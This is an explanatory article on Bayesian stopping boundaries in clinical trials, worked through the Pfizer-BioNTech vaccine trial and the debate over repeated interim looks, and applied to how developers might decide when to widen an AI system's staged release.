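# Bayesian stopping boundaries for deciding when to widen an AI system's deployment

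## How does a Bayesian clinical trial decide when to stop, and what would such a rule decide for an AI system?

A clinical trial gives one group of people a treatment and another group a comparison, often a placebo, and counts what happens to both. Large trials run for months or years, so the people in charge usually schedule interim looks, which are analyses of the data so far, at which they may stop or change the trial. They also set a stopping boundary in advance, a threshold that triggers a decision if the data cross it at a look. In a Bayesian trial, the boundary is a probability. The statisticians start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible sizes of the treatment's effect before any data arrive. They update it with the data to get the posterior. The trial can stop if the posterior gives a high enough probability that the effect is better than a size chosen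 in advance.

Developers of AI systems face a similar decision. They often release a system first to a limited group, then to a growing share of users, then to everyone, and before each expansion someone has to judge whether the experience so far justifies it. A stopping boundary like those used in clinical trials could set the criteria for that judgement before the data come in. Whether it would work depends on the details of how such boundaries operate. The 2020 trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 is a good example because its design was Bayesian and its protocol, analysis plan and results are all public.

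Trials stop early for reasons of ethics and cost. Zhou and Ji (2021), in their review *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, describe the usual case, in which an interim analysis shows that the new drug is better than standard care and continuing would keep it from people who could benefit. Hagar, Golchi and Klein (2025), in *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities*, add the opposite case, in which the treatment shows little promise and stopping saves resources for something better.

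Stopping early can also be a mistake, so designers track two probabilities. The type I error rate is the probability of declaring success when the null hypothesis is true, meaning the treatment does not reach the minimum effect that counts. Power is the probability of declaring success when the effect is real. Designers calculate both over all looks together, because each additional look gives a poor treatment another chance to meet the success threshold by luck. A design's operating characteristics are how often it reaches right and wrong decisions under various assumptions about the truth, and statisticians usually estimate them by simulation.

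### The vaccine trial and its boundaries

Under Pfizer's trial protocol, *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, investigators planned to randomise 43,998 people, half to two doses of vaccine and half to placebo, and count first confirmed cases of COVID-19. The main analysis included cases from seven days after the second dose, among participants with no evidence of earlier infection. Vaccine efficacy (VE) is one minus the ratio of the illness rate in the vaccine group to the rate in the placebo group, so an efficacy of 60 percent means the vaccine group's illness rate was 60 percent lower.

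The trial would succeed if the data made it very probable that efficacy exceeded 30 percent. That threshold comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wanted an observed efficacy of at least 50 percent, with the lower end of the uncertainty interval above 30 percent.

Nobody knew how fast the epidemic would move, so Pfizer scheduled its analyses by the number of cases rather than by date. It planned four interim analyses and a final one at 164 cases.

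| Look | Total cases | Success if vaccine-group cases are at most | Futility if vaccine-group cases are at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim 1 (later dropped) | 32 | 6 | 15 |
| Interim 2 | 62 | 15 | 26 |
| Interim 3 | 92 | 25 | 35 |
| Interim 4 | 120 | 35 | no futility rule |
| Final | 164 | 53 | not applicable |

The success column follows from two probability thresholds. Pfizer would declare the vaccine effective if the posterior probability that its efficacy was above 30 percent exceeded 0.995 at an interim look, or 0.986 at the final analysis. The threshold is the same at every interim look, but the observed efficacy needed to reach it falls from 76.9 percent at 32 cases to 58.8 percent at 120, because a smaller observed effect is sufficient when there are more data.

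Pfizer chose the two thresholds to hold the type I error rate to 2.5 percent. In the protocol's table of operating characteristics, a vaccine with a true efficacy of exactly 30 percent has a 2.1 percent chance of being declared a success. That chance rises to 43.9 percent at a true efficacy of 50 percent and to more than 99.9 percent at 70 percent. The protocol states 90 percent power at a true efficacy of 60 percent, but the table, which counts a trial stopped for futility as a failure, gives 86.6 percent. Looking early is attractive because, according to the table, a vaccine with a true efficacy of 80 percent had a 72 percent chance of crossing the success boundary at 32 cases and a 96 percent chance of having crossed it by 62.

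### One posterior, step by step

The formulas are in Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020). Suppose the trial has reached the interim analysis at 62 cases, with 15 of them in the vaccine group.

The first step is to express vaccine efficacy (VE) as a probability that investigators can estimate from case counts. Let θ be the probability that a given case comes from the vaccine group. If the two groups are the same size and investigators follow them for the same length of time, then θ = (1 − VE)/(2 − VE). A vaccine with no effect gives θ = 0.5, because a case is then equally likely to come from either group. An efficacy of 30 percent gives 0.7/1.7, or 0.4118, and an efficacy of 95 percent gives about 0.048. Efficacy is therefore above 30 percent exactly when θ is below 0.4118. Given a total of 62 cases, for example, the number in the vaccine group follows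 a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 62 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ.

For its prior, Pfizer used a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 that suits unknown proportions, with parameters 0.700102 and 1. Its mean is 0.4118, which corresponds to 30 percent efficacy. The distribution is very wide. Its central 95 percent runs from an efficacy of 99.5 percent down to minus 2,620 percent, which would mean the vaccine multiplied the risk of illness by 27. Pfizer called the prior pessimistic, which is a little generous to the design, because the curve is skewed and puts about 54 percent of its probability on efficacies above 30 percent. The prior is weak, with about as much weight as 1.7 observed cases.

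A beta prior and a binomial count combine by addition. If n is the total number of cases and v the number in the vaccine group, the posterior is

Beta(0.700102 + v, 1 + n − v).

With v = 15 and n = 62, the posterior is Beta(15.700102, 48). Its mean is 0.246, which corresponds to an efficacy of about 67 percent. The raw data give 68.1 percent, and the small difference is due to the prior.

The last step is to find the area under the posterior curve below 0.4118. It is 0.9975, which exceeds 0.995, so the trial has crossed its boundary. If 16 of the 62 cases had been in the vaccine group instead of 15, the posterior would have been Beta(16.700102, 47), the area would have been 0.9943, and the trial would have continued. The table therefore gives 15 as the largest number of vaccine-group cases that still crosses the boundary.

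The number 0.9975 is a posterior probability about this vaccine, given these data and this prior. The 2.5 percent error rate is how often the whole procedure would pass a vaccine that should fail, if the trial could be run many times. The designers chose the thresholds for the posterior probability based on this error rate.

### What happened in November 2020

The look at 32 cases never took place. Fortune (2020) reported that medical experts had disputed the wisdom of analysing the data so early, and that other vaccine makers planned to wait longer. Pfizer's analysis plan gives "operational reasons" for skipping it, while the companies' announcement (BioNTech, 2020) says they dropped it after discussion with the FDA. The boundaries for the other looks did not change.

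Cases then came in faster than planned. According to Pfizer's *Summary of Clinical Efficacy* (2021), the analysis meant for 62 cases covered 94, with data up to 4 November. The trial's data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts, did the analysis on 8 November, and the next day BioNTech (2020) announced an efficacy above 90 percent. If follow-up was equal in both groups, at most 8 of the 94 cases were in the vaccine group. The nearest boundary in the table was 25 vaccine-group cases out of 92, an observed efficacy of 62.7 percent, as a Pfizer spokesperson told Castaneda, a trade journalist. Because the boundary is a probability, it applies to 94 cases as well as to 92.

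The companies continued the trial to its final analysis, as they had already said they would, in order to study other outcomes. Nine days after that first announcement, Pfizer (2020) reported 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Ji and Yuan (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, reproduced the published result from the formula above. The posterior probability that efficacy is above 30 percent is greater than 0.9999, and the probability that it is above 90 percent is 0.98. With a flatter prior, the efficacy estimate moves from 94.6 to 95.0 percent. Ji and Yuan would have preferred a model that treats each group's infections as a separate count among its participants, but it shifts the 95 percent interval only from 90.3–97.6 to 90.9–97.9.

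Their main complaint is that the journal article on the trial called its Bayesian credible intervals confidence intervals and mentioned the posterior probabilities only in its discussion. A 95 percent credible interval contains the true efficacy with probability 0.95, given the data and the prior. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true efficacy in 95 percent of repeated trials. The boundary used posterior probabilities, so it would have been natural to report those first.

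The trial was an easy test of the stopping rule, though, because with an efficacy near 95 percent, almost any sensible boundary would have led to the same decision at the same look. The trial does show that a large organisation could write a Bayesian rule in advance, keep it through a change of schedule and apply it under great public pressure. The only evidence for close cases is the simulated table, in which a vaccine with 50 percent efficacy passes less than half the time.

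Pfizer's boundary is flat across the interim looks and slightly looser at the end. Two older designs illustrate the range of possible shapes. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a boundary that is equally strict at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that is very strict early and looser later. With five evenly spaced looks and an overall two-sided error rate of 5 percent, Pocock's boundary requires an effect of about 2.41 standard errors each time. O'Brien and Fleming's starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04, barely more than the 1.96 that a trial with a single analysis would need. Pocock's design therefore stops sooner for a moderately good treatment but requires a larger effect at the final analysis, whereas O'Brien and Fleming's stops early only on overwhelming results. Zhou and Ji show how to choose Bayesian posterior thresholds that reproduce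 either boundary, and they cite earlier work that came close to both by adjusting the prior. The O'Brien–Fleming shape is clearly appealing for the release of an AI system, since the first users are few and often hand-picked.

### Stopping because success has become unlikely

The right-hand column of the table shows the futility boundary, which ends a trial when it is unlikely to succeed even with the data still to come. Applying this boundary requires forecasting whether the final analysis will be a success. The forecast depends on the posterior, which describes the treatment given the data so far, and on how many observations remain.

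The usual tool is the predictive probability of success, which Hagar and colleagues define as the probability, given the data so far, that the posterior probability at the final analysis will reach its threshold. They describe a simulation that works for almost any model:

1. Draw a possible value of the unknown quantity from the current posterior.
2. Using that value, simulate the observations still to come and add them to the real ones.
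3. Compute the final posterior from the completed data and note whether it passes the threshold.

Repeating this thousands of times and taking the share of passes gives the predictive probability. Drawing a fresh value each time carries the present uncertainty about the treatment into the forecast. Using only the best current estimate would make the forecast too certain. A trial can also stop for success if the predictive probability is high enough.

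The vaccine trial needed no simulation, because averaging a binomial count over a beta posterior gives the beta-binomial distribution, which has an exact formula. Pfizer would declare futility if the predictive probability fell below 5 percent. Suppose the look at 62 cases had found 26 in the vaccine group and 36 in the placebo group. Final success requires at most 53 vaccine cases out of 164, so at most 27 of the remaining 102 cases could be in the vaccine group. That is 26 percent, compared with 42 percent so far. The beta-binomial probabilities from 0 to 27 sum to 2.5 percent, so Pfizer would declare futility. With 25 vaccine cases out of 62, the predictive probability would be 5.2 percent and the trial would continue.

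In the futile trial, the vaccine group still has fewer cases than the placebo group. The estimated efficacy is 28 percent, and the posterior probability that the true value exceeds the 30 percent minimum is about 0.46. At the 92-case look, the futility boundary is 35 vaccine cases against 57 placebo cases. That is an estimated efficacy of 38.6 percent, and the probability that efficacy exceeds 30 percent is nearly 0.75. The rule would still end the trial, because 72 further cases are too few to raise that probability to 0.986. If the trial were planned to collect more cases, the same data might not count as futile.

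A futility rule can be binding, meaning the trial must stop once it crosses the boundary, or non-binding, meaning the sponsor may continue. The choice affects the false-positive rate because futility stops end some trials of ineffective treatments that might later have met the success threshold by chance. A designer who counts on those stops can set a slightly easier success threshold, but the stated false-positive rate then holds only if the futility rule is always followed. If the sponsor wants to be able to overrule it, the success thresholds must be strict enough to control the false-positive rate without any futility stops.

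Pfizer's plan made both its efficacy and futility boundaries non-binding, and let the company change the futility boundary in response to later decisions about the programme. The 2.1 percent error rate in the table nonetheless assumes that the trial always stops when it crosses the futility boundary. A rough normal approximation suggests that ignoring every futility stop would add about 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, keeping it under 2.5 percent. The difference could be larger with a more aggressive futility rule, and a developer who used this method would have to decide early whether crossing the futility boundary must end a stage.

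### From a trial to a staged release

Most parts of a Bayesian clinical trial have a counterpart in the staged release of an AI system. The developer first gives access to a limited group, perhaps its own staff and some invited customers. It then opens the system to a growing share of users, and finally makes it generally available. Each stage produces data on how the system behaves in real use, and the developer can take an interim look at that data during the stage or at its end.

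| Vaccine trial | Staged release of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Participant followed over time | Session, or another unit of use |
| Confirmed case of COVID-19 | Harmful event of a kind defined in advance |
| Vaccine efficacy | Harm rate: expected number of harmful events per unit of use |
| Minimum efficacy of 30 percent | Tolerance: highest harm rate at which wider deployment would be accepted |
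| Placebo group | Users of the previous version, or no comparison group |
| Look after a set number of cases | Look after a set number of sessions |
| Type I error: passing a vaccine that is not good enough | False expansion: widening deployment although the harm rate is at or above the tolerance |
| Efficacy boundary | Expansion boundary: permits wider deployment |
| Futility boundary | Futility boundary: ends a stage that is unlikely to succeed |
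| Safety boundary | Halting boundary: stops or reverses the release |

Two of these rows leave out real differences between the vaccine trial and an AI deployment. In the trial, the vaccine and placebo groups lived through the same epidemic, so a surge in infections raised cases in both, and the split of cases between them still measured only the vaccine's effect. A developer can get the same protection by randomly assigning users to the new system or the old one. The arithmetic above then carries over almost unchanged, with θ as the share of harmful events that come from the new system. But this comparison can only show whether the new system is better or worse than the old one. A developer that wants to know whether harm is rare enough in absolute terms, or that has no earlier system to compare with, must estimate the harm rate itself, which requires a different form of the rule.

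The timing of the looks also differs. Pfizer could wait for 62 cases because the epidemic would have produced them in the placebo group even if the vaccine had worked perfectly. In a release without a comparison group, harmful events come only from the system being released. A developer who scheduled the first look after 62 harmful events would be waiting for the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and if the system were safe, the look might never come. A release rule therefore has to time its looks by the amount of use, and treat a long run of sessions without harm as its main evidence.

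The trial's null hypothesis was that the vaccine was not good enough. The null hypothesis for an expansion boundary should likewise be that the AI system is not safe enough, so deployment widens only if there is a high posterior probability that the harm rate is below the tolerance. Many product teams instead test for a significant worsening and go ahead if they find none, so a small or careless test makes it easier to proceed.

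### Why a release needs three boundaries

A release decision needs more than a single threshold with wider access on one side and withdrawal on the other, as the vaccine trial's analysis at 62 cases shows. Up to 15 cases in the vaccine group meant success and 26 or more meant futility, but between 16 and 25 the only reasonable decision was to keep collecting data. Even a result of 26 would not have indicated that the vaccine was harming anyone.

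For an AI system, the corresponding finding would be that the system will not be shown safe within the stage's budget of sessions, time and money. Its harm rate may be a little above the tolerance, or so little below it that a stage of this size cannot distinguish the two. After a futility crossing, the developer should stop spending the stage's budget in the hope of a pass. The developer can then hold access at its present level, change the system and start again, or run a longer stage. A futility crossing alone would not justify taking the system away from people who already use it.

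Demonstrated harm does supply one, and the vaccine trial had a separate rule for it. Vaccines can in rare cases make a later infection worse, so an appendix to Pfizer's protocol deals with severe COVID-19 by itself. The team supporting the monitoring committee was to review severe cases as they arrived, without waiting for an interim look. The stopping rule applied when the split between the groups was so lopsided against the vaccine that chance alone would produce one at least as bad no more than 5 percent of the time. With 7 severe cases in total, all 7 had to be in the vaccine group; with 20, it took 15. This rule was not Bayesian, and had no prior. It was a coin-tossing calculation simple enough to look up in a table. (The protocol's text and its table disagree about 9 severe cases. The text asks for all 9 in the vaccine group and the table for 8. The table has the arithmetic right.)

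A rule this strict is slow when events are few. If the vaccine had tripled the risk of severe disease, the chance that all of the first 7 severe cases would be in the vaccine group would be only 13 percent. Pfizer therefore added an alert rule with a lower bar, which at 7 severe cases required only 5 in the vaccine group. An alert called for further action, starting with a committee review, but did not by itself stop enrolment. A vaccine that tripled the risk would trigger the alert 76 percent of the time, and a harmless one would trigger it 23 percent of the time. These percentages are for a single check at 7 cases, so a team that checks after every severe case will raise more false alarms. They are easy to accept because the first response to an alert is a committee meeting.

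An AI release could use most of this arrangement. The developer would apply the expansion and futility boundaries at scheduled looks, to the harm rate for which it has set a tolerance. It would apply the halting boundary continuously, to the most serious events, and would require much less evidence to halt than to expand, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a week of preventable injuries. The halting boundary would also have to take precedence, because a system can stay well within the tolerance for common, mild harms while a few grave incidents accumulate, just as a vaccine could have prevented most infections and made the remaining ones more dangerous.

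The trial's boundaries were not binding, a feature that transfers less well to AI deployment. When the committee found that a safety rule had been met, it could only make a recommendation, and Pfizer's management made the final decision. The efficacy boundary could also be overruled, and the companies did no harm when they crossed it and kept the trial running to collect more data. A developer that waits after crossing an expansion boundary delays access for prospective users, but one that continues after crossing a halting boundary exposes current users to the risk, so the case for making the halting boundary binding is much stronger.

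## What does a Bayesian boundary guarantee when the data are examined repeatedly?

Pfizer chose its posterior thresholds so that a vaccine with an efficacy of exactly 30 percent would pass no more than 2.5 percent of the time across all looks at the data. The developer of an AI system could skip that calibration and expand deployment whenever the posterior probability that the harm rate is below the tolerance reaches 0.95. If its prior correctly described the systems it builds, at most 5 percent of its decisions to expand would be mistaken, however often it looked at the data. But far more than 5 percent of the systems whose harm rate is exactly at the tolerance could pass, and that share would rise with every additional look.

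### Calibration under the prior

Suppose statisticians run a long series of trials, each of a different treatment, and the true effects follow the distribution they use as their prior. In each trial, they declare success once the posterior probability that the treatment is good enough reaches 0.95. At least 95 percent of those declarations will be correct, however often the statisticians look at the data. Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed*, prove this for trials that compare two success rates, and the argument also works for any other outcome.

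Let G be the event that the treatment is good enough, D the data in hand when the trial stops, and S the event that it stops for success. Then

Pr(G | S) = E[ Pr(G | D) | S ] ≥ 0.95.

The equality holds because the probability of G among successful trials is the average of its probabilities given each possible set of final data. The inequality holds because a trial stops for success only when Pr(G | D) is at least 0.95, so the average must also be at least 0.95. If 1,000 trials stop for success, 400 at a posterior of 0.95 and 600 at 0.98, about 380 of the 400 and 588 of the 600 will be correct, which is 96.8 percent of the total.

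The posterior needs no correction for how often or when the data are examined. The decision to stop depends only on data already collected, so for anyone who has those data, the stopping adds no information about the treatment. In Bayes' theorem, the stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor for every possible effect, and the factor cancels. This is an instance of the likelihood principle, which holds that data provide evidence about an unknown quantity only through the probability of what was observed under each of its possible values, so what the experimenters would have done with different data is irrelevant.

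The guarantee holds only if the true effects follow the analysis prior and the statistical model is right. For an AI release, that includes the harm rate staying the same while the data accumulate. The reasons for stopping must also be in the data. If a product manager orders an early look after hearing of complaints that never reached the logs, its timing reflects information that the posterior doesn't include.

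Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Repeated Bayesian Interim Analysis Consequence-Free?*, use the same kind of averaging to show that, under these conditions, the posterior mean also stays unbiased after early stopping and 95 percent credible intervals still contain the true effect 95 percent of the time.

The Bayesian guarantee applies across a mix of good and bad treatments in the proportions the prior describes. Regulators usually limit the type I error rate, which is the probability of declaring a treatment effective when it is not. A posterior threshold of 0.95 does not keep that rate at 5 percent.

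### How the error rate grows with the number of looks

Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, measured the increase by simulation. Each simulated trial collects up to 500 measurements of a treatment's effect, which vary around the true effect with a standard deviation of 1. The trial counts as a success if the posterior probability that the effect is above zero exceeds 0.95 at any one of its evenly spaced analyses. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, so wide that it hardly influences the result.

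When the treatment had no effect, the trial declared success 5 percent of the time with a single analysis at the end. This rose to 13 percent with five analyses, 17 percent with ten, and 40 percent with an analysis after every measurement. Power, calculated for a true effect of 0.11, rose much less, from 80 to 93 percent.

With a prior this weak, the Bayesian rule is nearly the same as an ordinary significance test. The posterior probability that the effect is positive almost equals one minus the one-sided p-value. That p-value is the probability that a useless treatment would produce data at least this favourable. Stopping when the posterior passes 0.95 is therefore nearly the same as stopping when the p-value falls below 0.05, and repeated testing inflates the false positive rate just as it did in the trials for which Pocock, O'Brien and Fleming designed their boundaries. If the trial had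 no maximum size, that rate would approach 100 percent. A release dashboard that recalculates the posterior every hour is more like a trial with 500 looks than one with five.

Only looks that can end in success add to this error. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, added looks to the design of BALTI-2, a trial of salbutamol for people with acute respiratory distress syndrome. The type I error rate rose above its 2.5 percent target when looks could stop the trial for success, but generally fell, along with the power, when they could stop it only for futility. A developer can therefore check a halting boundary continuously without making false expansion more likely, but it has to limit how many looks can lead to expansion.

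Combining a rule for stopping early for success with one for stopping for futility does not fix the inflated type I error rate. When Massonnaud and colleagues added a futility rule to their trial, the rate mostly stayed well above 5 percent with several analyses, and power fell.

### Why 40 percent error and 95 percent correctness are compatible

Massonnaud and colleagues also counted how many of the declared successes were real. They used the same prior for every analysis, which they call the investigator's, and drew the true effects from a distribution representing an outside reviewer's beliefs. Both are centred on zero, so half of all treatments work, but the reviewer may expect smaller effects than the investigator does.

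| Analyses | Useless treatments that pass (weak prior) | Odds that a success is real, if the reviewer shares the investigator's prior | Odds that a success is real, if the prior is weak and the reviewer sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 332 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 5 | 13% | 82 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 17% | 55 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 100 | 31% | 27 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 500 | 40% | 22 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

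In the column for a shared prior, both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.25. The odds fall steeply as analyses become more frequent, but they stay above 19 to 1, the minimum the theorem guarantees. With one analysis, a typical success ends with a posterior far above 0.95, so the average over successes is high. With an analysis after every measurement, the trial stops as soon as the posterior passes 0.95, so nearly every success ends just above that threshold. When both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the odds fall from 47 to 1 to exactly the guaranteed 19 to 1.

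The sceptical reviewer's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.05, while the investigator's has one of 10. The chance that the effect lies within 0.1 of zero is therefore 95 percent for the reviewer and 0.8 percent for the investigator. Effects this small are hard to distinguish from zero, since even 500 measurements leave a standard error of 0.045. If the reviewer is right, the investigator's prior does not describe the treatments under test, so the theorem does not apply, and a third of the successes are false.

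The type I error rate is the extreme case, in which the reviewer is certain that the effect is exactly zero. It can reach 40 percent without contradicting the theorem because a wide prior puts almost no weight on effects near zero. Most ineffective treatments under such a prior are harmful and unlikely to pass. When half of all treatments work, the odds that a success is real equal the pass rate of effective treatments divided by that of ineffective ones. If those odds are at least 19 to 1, ineffective treatments as a group pass at most 5.3 percent of the time. In the simulations with a shared prior, their pass rate stayed below 5 percent even with 500 analyses.

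The sceptical reviewer may often be closer to the truth about AI systems. If a developer improves each system until its test results look just good enough and then releases it, many of its systems will have harm rates slightly above or below the tolerance, where repeated looks at the data cause the most errors.

### Is there a penalty for looking?

Statisticians have argued for decades about what a Bayesian boundary guarantees when the data are examined repeatedly. Donald Berry, an early advocate of Bayesian trials, wrote, as quoted by Massonnaud and colleagues, "There is no penalty for continual data analysis with the possibility of stopping". His argument rests on the likelihood principle. Frank Harrell, another biostatistician, has also recommended using posterior probabilities to make go/no-go decisions as often as necessary.

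Arjas and Gasbarra would have regulators drop the type I error rate altogether. They argue that a regulator about to approve a drug wants to know how likely it is that the drug does not work, and the type I error rate can be a poor guide to that. Suppose that every trial has a 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power. If one in five of the treatments tested works, 20 percent of the positive results are false, and if only one in ten works, 36 percent are. Arjas and Gasbarra propose controlling this share directly, and call it the false discovery probability. The theorem keeps it below the chosen limit without preliminary simulation or adjustment for repeated looks. Regulators would approve the prior for declaring success, which could be sceptical, and sponsors would choose their own prior for futility.

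They also point out that when a regulator caps the total error rate, as is usual, every added look at the data requires stricter thresholds and lowers the chance of detecting a treatment that works.

Liu and colleagues, two of whom work at the FDA, simulated trials of up to 100 patients, with interim looks after 40 and 70 patients, in which a treatment had to beat a response rate of 60 percent. When the analysis prior matched the distribution of true response rates, the interim looks barely changed bias and interval coverage, as the mathematics predicts, but they doubled the share of successes that were false, from 4.6 to 9.5 percent.

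That result is weaker evidence against Berry's position than it appears. Liu and colleagues set the posterior threshold at 0.689 because that value kept false successes just under 5 percent in a trial with no interim looks. But a threshold of 0.689 guarantees only that at most 31.1 percent of successes are false, and 9.5 percent is well below that limit. Guaranteeing 5 percent under the prior requires a threshold of 0.95.

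The results with mismatched priors are more serious. With a nearly flat prior, which many trials use, the interim looks raised the share of false successes from 6.0 to 13.1 percent. They had little effect on the estimates. The average estimated response rate was about half a percentage point too high, and the coverage of the 95 percent intervals fell from 94.8 to 94.4 percent. With an optimistic prior centred on a response rate of 70 percent and weighted as heavily as data from 30 patients, false successes rose from 12.2 to 26.5 percent. The intervals then contained the true rate only 69 percent of the time, but most of that shortfall came from the prior, since coverage was already 71 percent without interim looks.

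Everyone in this dispute accepts the theorem, but they disagree about whether anyone can trust a prior enough to rely on it. Arjas and Gasbarra answer that domain experts vet the prior before a trial begins, that the prior matters less as data accumulate, and that a trial can require a minimum number of patients before the first look. The minimum is a sensible precaution because, without it, early stopping cuts off the data when the prior still matters most. Arjas and Gasbarra themselves describe simulations by Zhou and Ji in which results got worse as the analysis prior moved away from the true distribution, and worse still with more looks.

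Massonnaud and colleagues add two practical objections. First, an investigator who controls errors only under their own prior may adopt a very lenient rule. With a prior of standard deviation 0.25 and a single analysis, a threshold of 0.701 holds the average pass rate of ineffective treatments at 5 percent. A reviewer who expects smaller effects would consider that rule far worse than one with a threshold of 0.95. Second, frequent analyses make the reported posterior less useful to others. If a trial stops as soon as its posterior passes 0.95, the reported posterior will be about 0.95 whatever the treatment, so a reader who requires 0.975 cannot tell whether the treatment would have reached it.

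Ryan and colleagues distinguish inference from decisions, which resolves part of the disagreement over repeated looks. For someone who accepts the prior, the posterior is the right summary of the data, however many times the data have been examined. The threshold for acting on the posterior is a separate choice, and it can take into account how often the rule will lead to a wrong decision. In an AI release, the developer chooses the prior and gains from expanding, while the users and regulators who bear the risk may hold quite different beliefs. An expansion boundary should therefore limit the type I error rate at the tolerance, because that limit does not require everyone to agree on a prior.

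### Setting thresholds for several looks

To set a threshold by simulation, designers first fix the prior and the schedule of looks, then proceed as follows:

1. Simulate many trials of a treatment exactly at the null value, and apply the stopping rule at every look.
2. Count the share of trials that declare success at any look. If it is above the permitted error rate, raise the threshold and repeat.
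3. Simulate trials of a treatment with an effect worth detecting, and enlarge the trial until enough of them succeed.

For a release rule, the null value is a harm rate equal to the tolerance, and enlarging the trial means observing more sessions. The error rate from simulation is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of simulated trials. If the true error rate is 2.5 percent, 10,000 simulated trials estimate it with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points.

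Massonnaud and colleagues calculated thresholds for their own trial that hold the error rate at 5 percent and power at 80 percent.

| Analyses | Posterior threshold | Maximum number of measurements | Average number if the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 561 | 423 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 627 | 394 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 669 | 393 |
| 20 | 0.992 | 705 | 399 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 775 | 423 |
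| 500 | 0.997 | 840 | 457 |

With five analyses, the correction raises the threshold to 0.983 and may make the trial 25 percent longer, but if the treatment works, the trial will on average need 21 percent fewer measurements than it would with one analysis. Nearly all of this saving comes from the first few analyses. Beyond ten, the burden of the stricter threshold outweighs the benefit of more chances to stop early. A developer planning a release would therefore gain little from testing its expansion boundary every day.

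To calculate these thresholds, the designers need to know the maximum number of looks in advance. A team that adds looks later would need to recalculate them or use an anytime-valid test, whose limit on the error rate holds however often the team examines the data.

A sceptical prior can also limit the error rate, with the threshold left at 0.95. In the trial that Massonnaud and colleagues simulated, a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 carries as much weight as 400 measurements that average zero. To reach a posterior of 0.95 against that prior, the observed effect must be 3.7 standard errors above zero after 100 measurements, but only 2.2 after 500. The boundary therefore has much the same shape as O'Brien and Fleming's. With this prior, the error rate stayed between 1 and 4 percent for anything from one to 500 analyses. However, power was only 61 to 70 percent, because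 the prior shrinks the estimates of real effects as well as chance ones.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a proper use of a prior. In *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that a prior should express real outside evidence, and that tuning it to reach an error rate makes the posterior hard to interpret. Arjas and Gasbarra, who oppose calibration in general, also consider adjusting the threshold more acceptable than adjusting the prior. A developer can justifiably use a sceptical prior if it truly doubts that its system is safe, but changing the threshold is more honest if it only wants a lower error rate.

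### Where in the trial the errors fall

Two stopping rules can have the same total error rate but differ greatly in when the errors occur. He and colleagues demonstrate this by redesigning HYPRESS, a German trial that tested whether hydrocortisone prevents septic shock in people with severe sepsis. The original trial used an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. The Bayesian version uses flat priors, with interim analyses after one third and two thirds of the patients, and applies the same posterior threshold at both of these and at the final analysis. Using exact calculation, they found that a threshold of 0.9890 and 356 patients give a type I error rate of 2.5 percent, and 80 percent power if hydrocortisone reduces the rate of septic shock from 40 to 25 percent.

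The error spent at a look is the probability that a useless treatment first crosses the boundary at that look. The constant threshold spends 1.03 of its 2.5 percentage points at the first look, or about 41 percent of the total, while an O'Brien–Fleming boundary spends 0.01 points there. The constant threshold behaves much like Pocock's boundary because, with a flat prior, a posterior probability of 0.9890 corresponds to an effect about 2.29 standard errors from zero, the same distance that Pocock's boundary requires for three analyses.

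Spending error early can let an effective treatment pass sooner. If hydrocortisone works as well as the designers hoped, it has a 29 percent chance of passing at the first look. But trials that succeed early tend to overestimate the effect, which is one reason regulators prefer boundaries that are strict at first. In an AI release, a constant threshold would put much of the risk of false expansion at the first look, when the data come from the least typical users.

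He and colleagues tested two remedies in a version of the trial with four interim looks and up to 368 patients. With a constant threshold of 0.9920, this version has 80.1 percent power and needs 242 patients on average if the treatment works. Raising the threshold to 0.9982 for the first two looks allows a lower threshold of 0.9880 afterwards. This increases power to 83.4 percent and the average number of patients to 256.

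The other remedy replaces the posterior at interim looks with the predictive probability of success, the forecast that Pfizer used for futility. Early in a trial, so many results are still to come that this probability is rarely near 0 or 1, so the rule seldom stops the trial then, even without a separate early threshold. One version stops when the predictive probability exceeds 0.8451 and requires a posterior above 0.9890 at the end. It has 83.3 percent power and needs 221 patients on average, which is higher power with fewer patients than the constant threshold. A more cautious version has 87.3 percent power but needs 304 patients.

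Designers can also first decide how much type I error to allow at each look and then calculate the thresholds. *Control of Type I Error Rates in Bayesian Sequential Designs* (Shi and Yin, 2019) gives theoretical and numerical methods for doing this. A developer could use them to reserve most of its permitted error for the later stages of a release.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) allows for both kinds of guarantee. It deals mainly with trials that use Bayesian methods for their primary conclusion. According to the FDA's announcement, the agency had promised such a draft in an agreement with the drug industry. The guidance was still a draft in early June, when the trade newsletter Clinical Leader reported on it in *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026). Even a final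 version would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

Sponsors must specify a trial's success criterion in advance, and they should specify one for each interim look. The usual form is Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The first inequality is reversed when lower values are better, as in an expansion boundary, where d is the harm rate and a is the tolerance.

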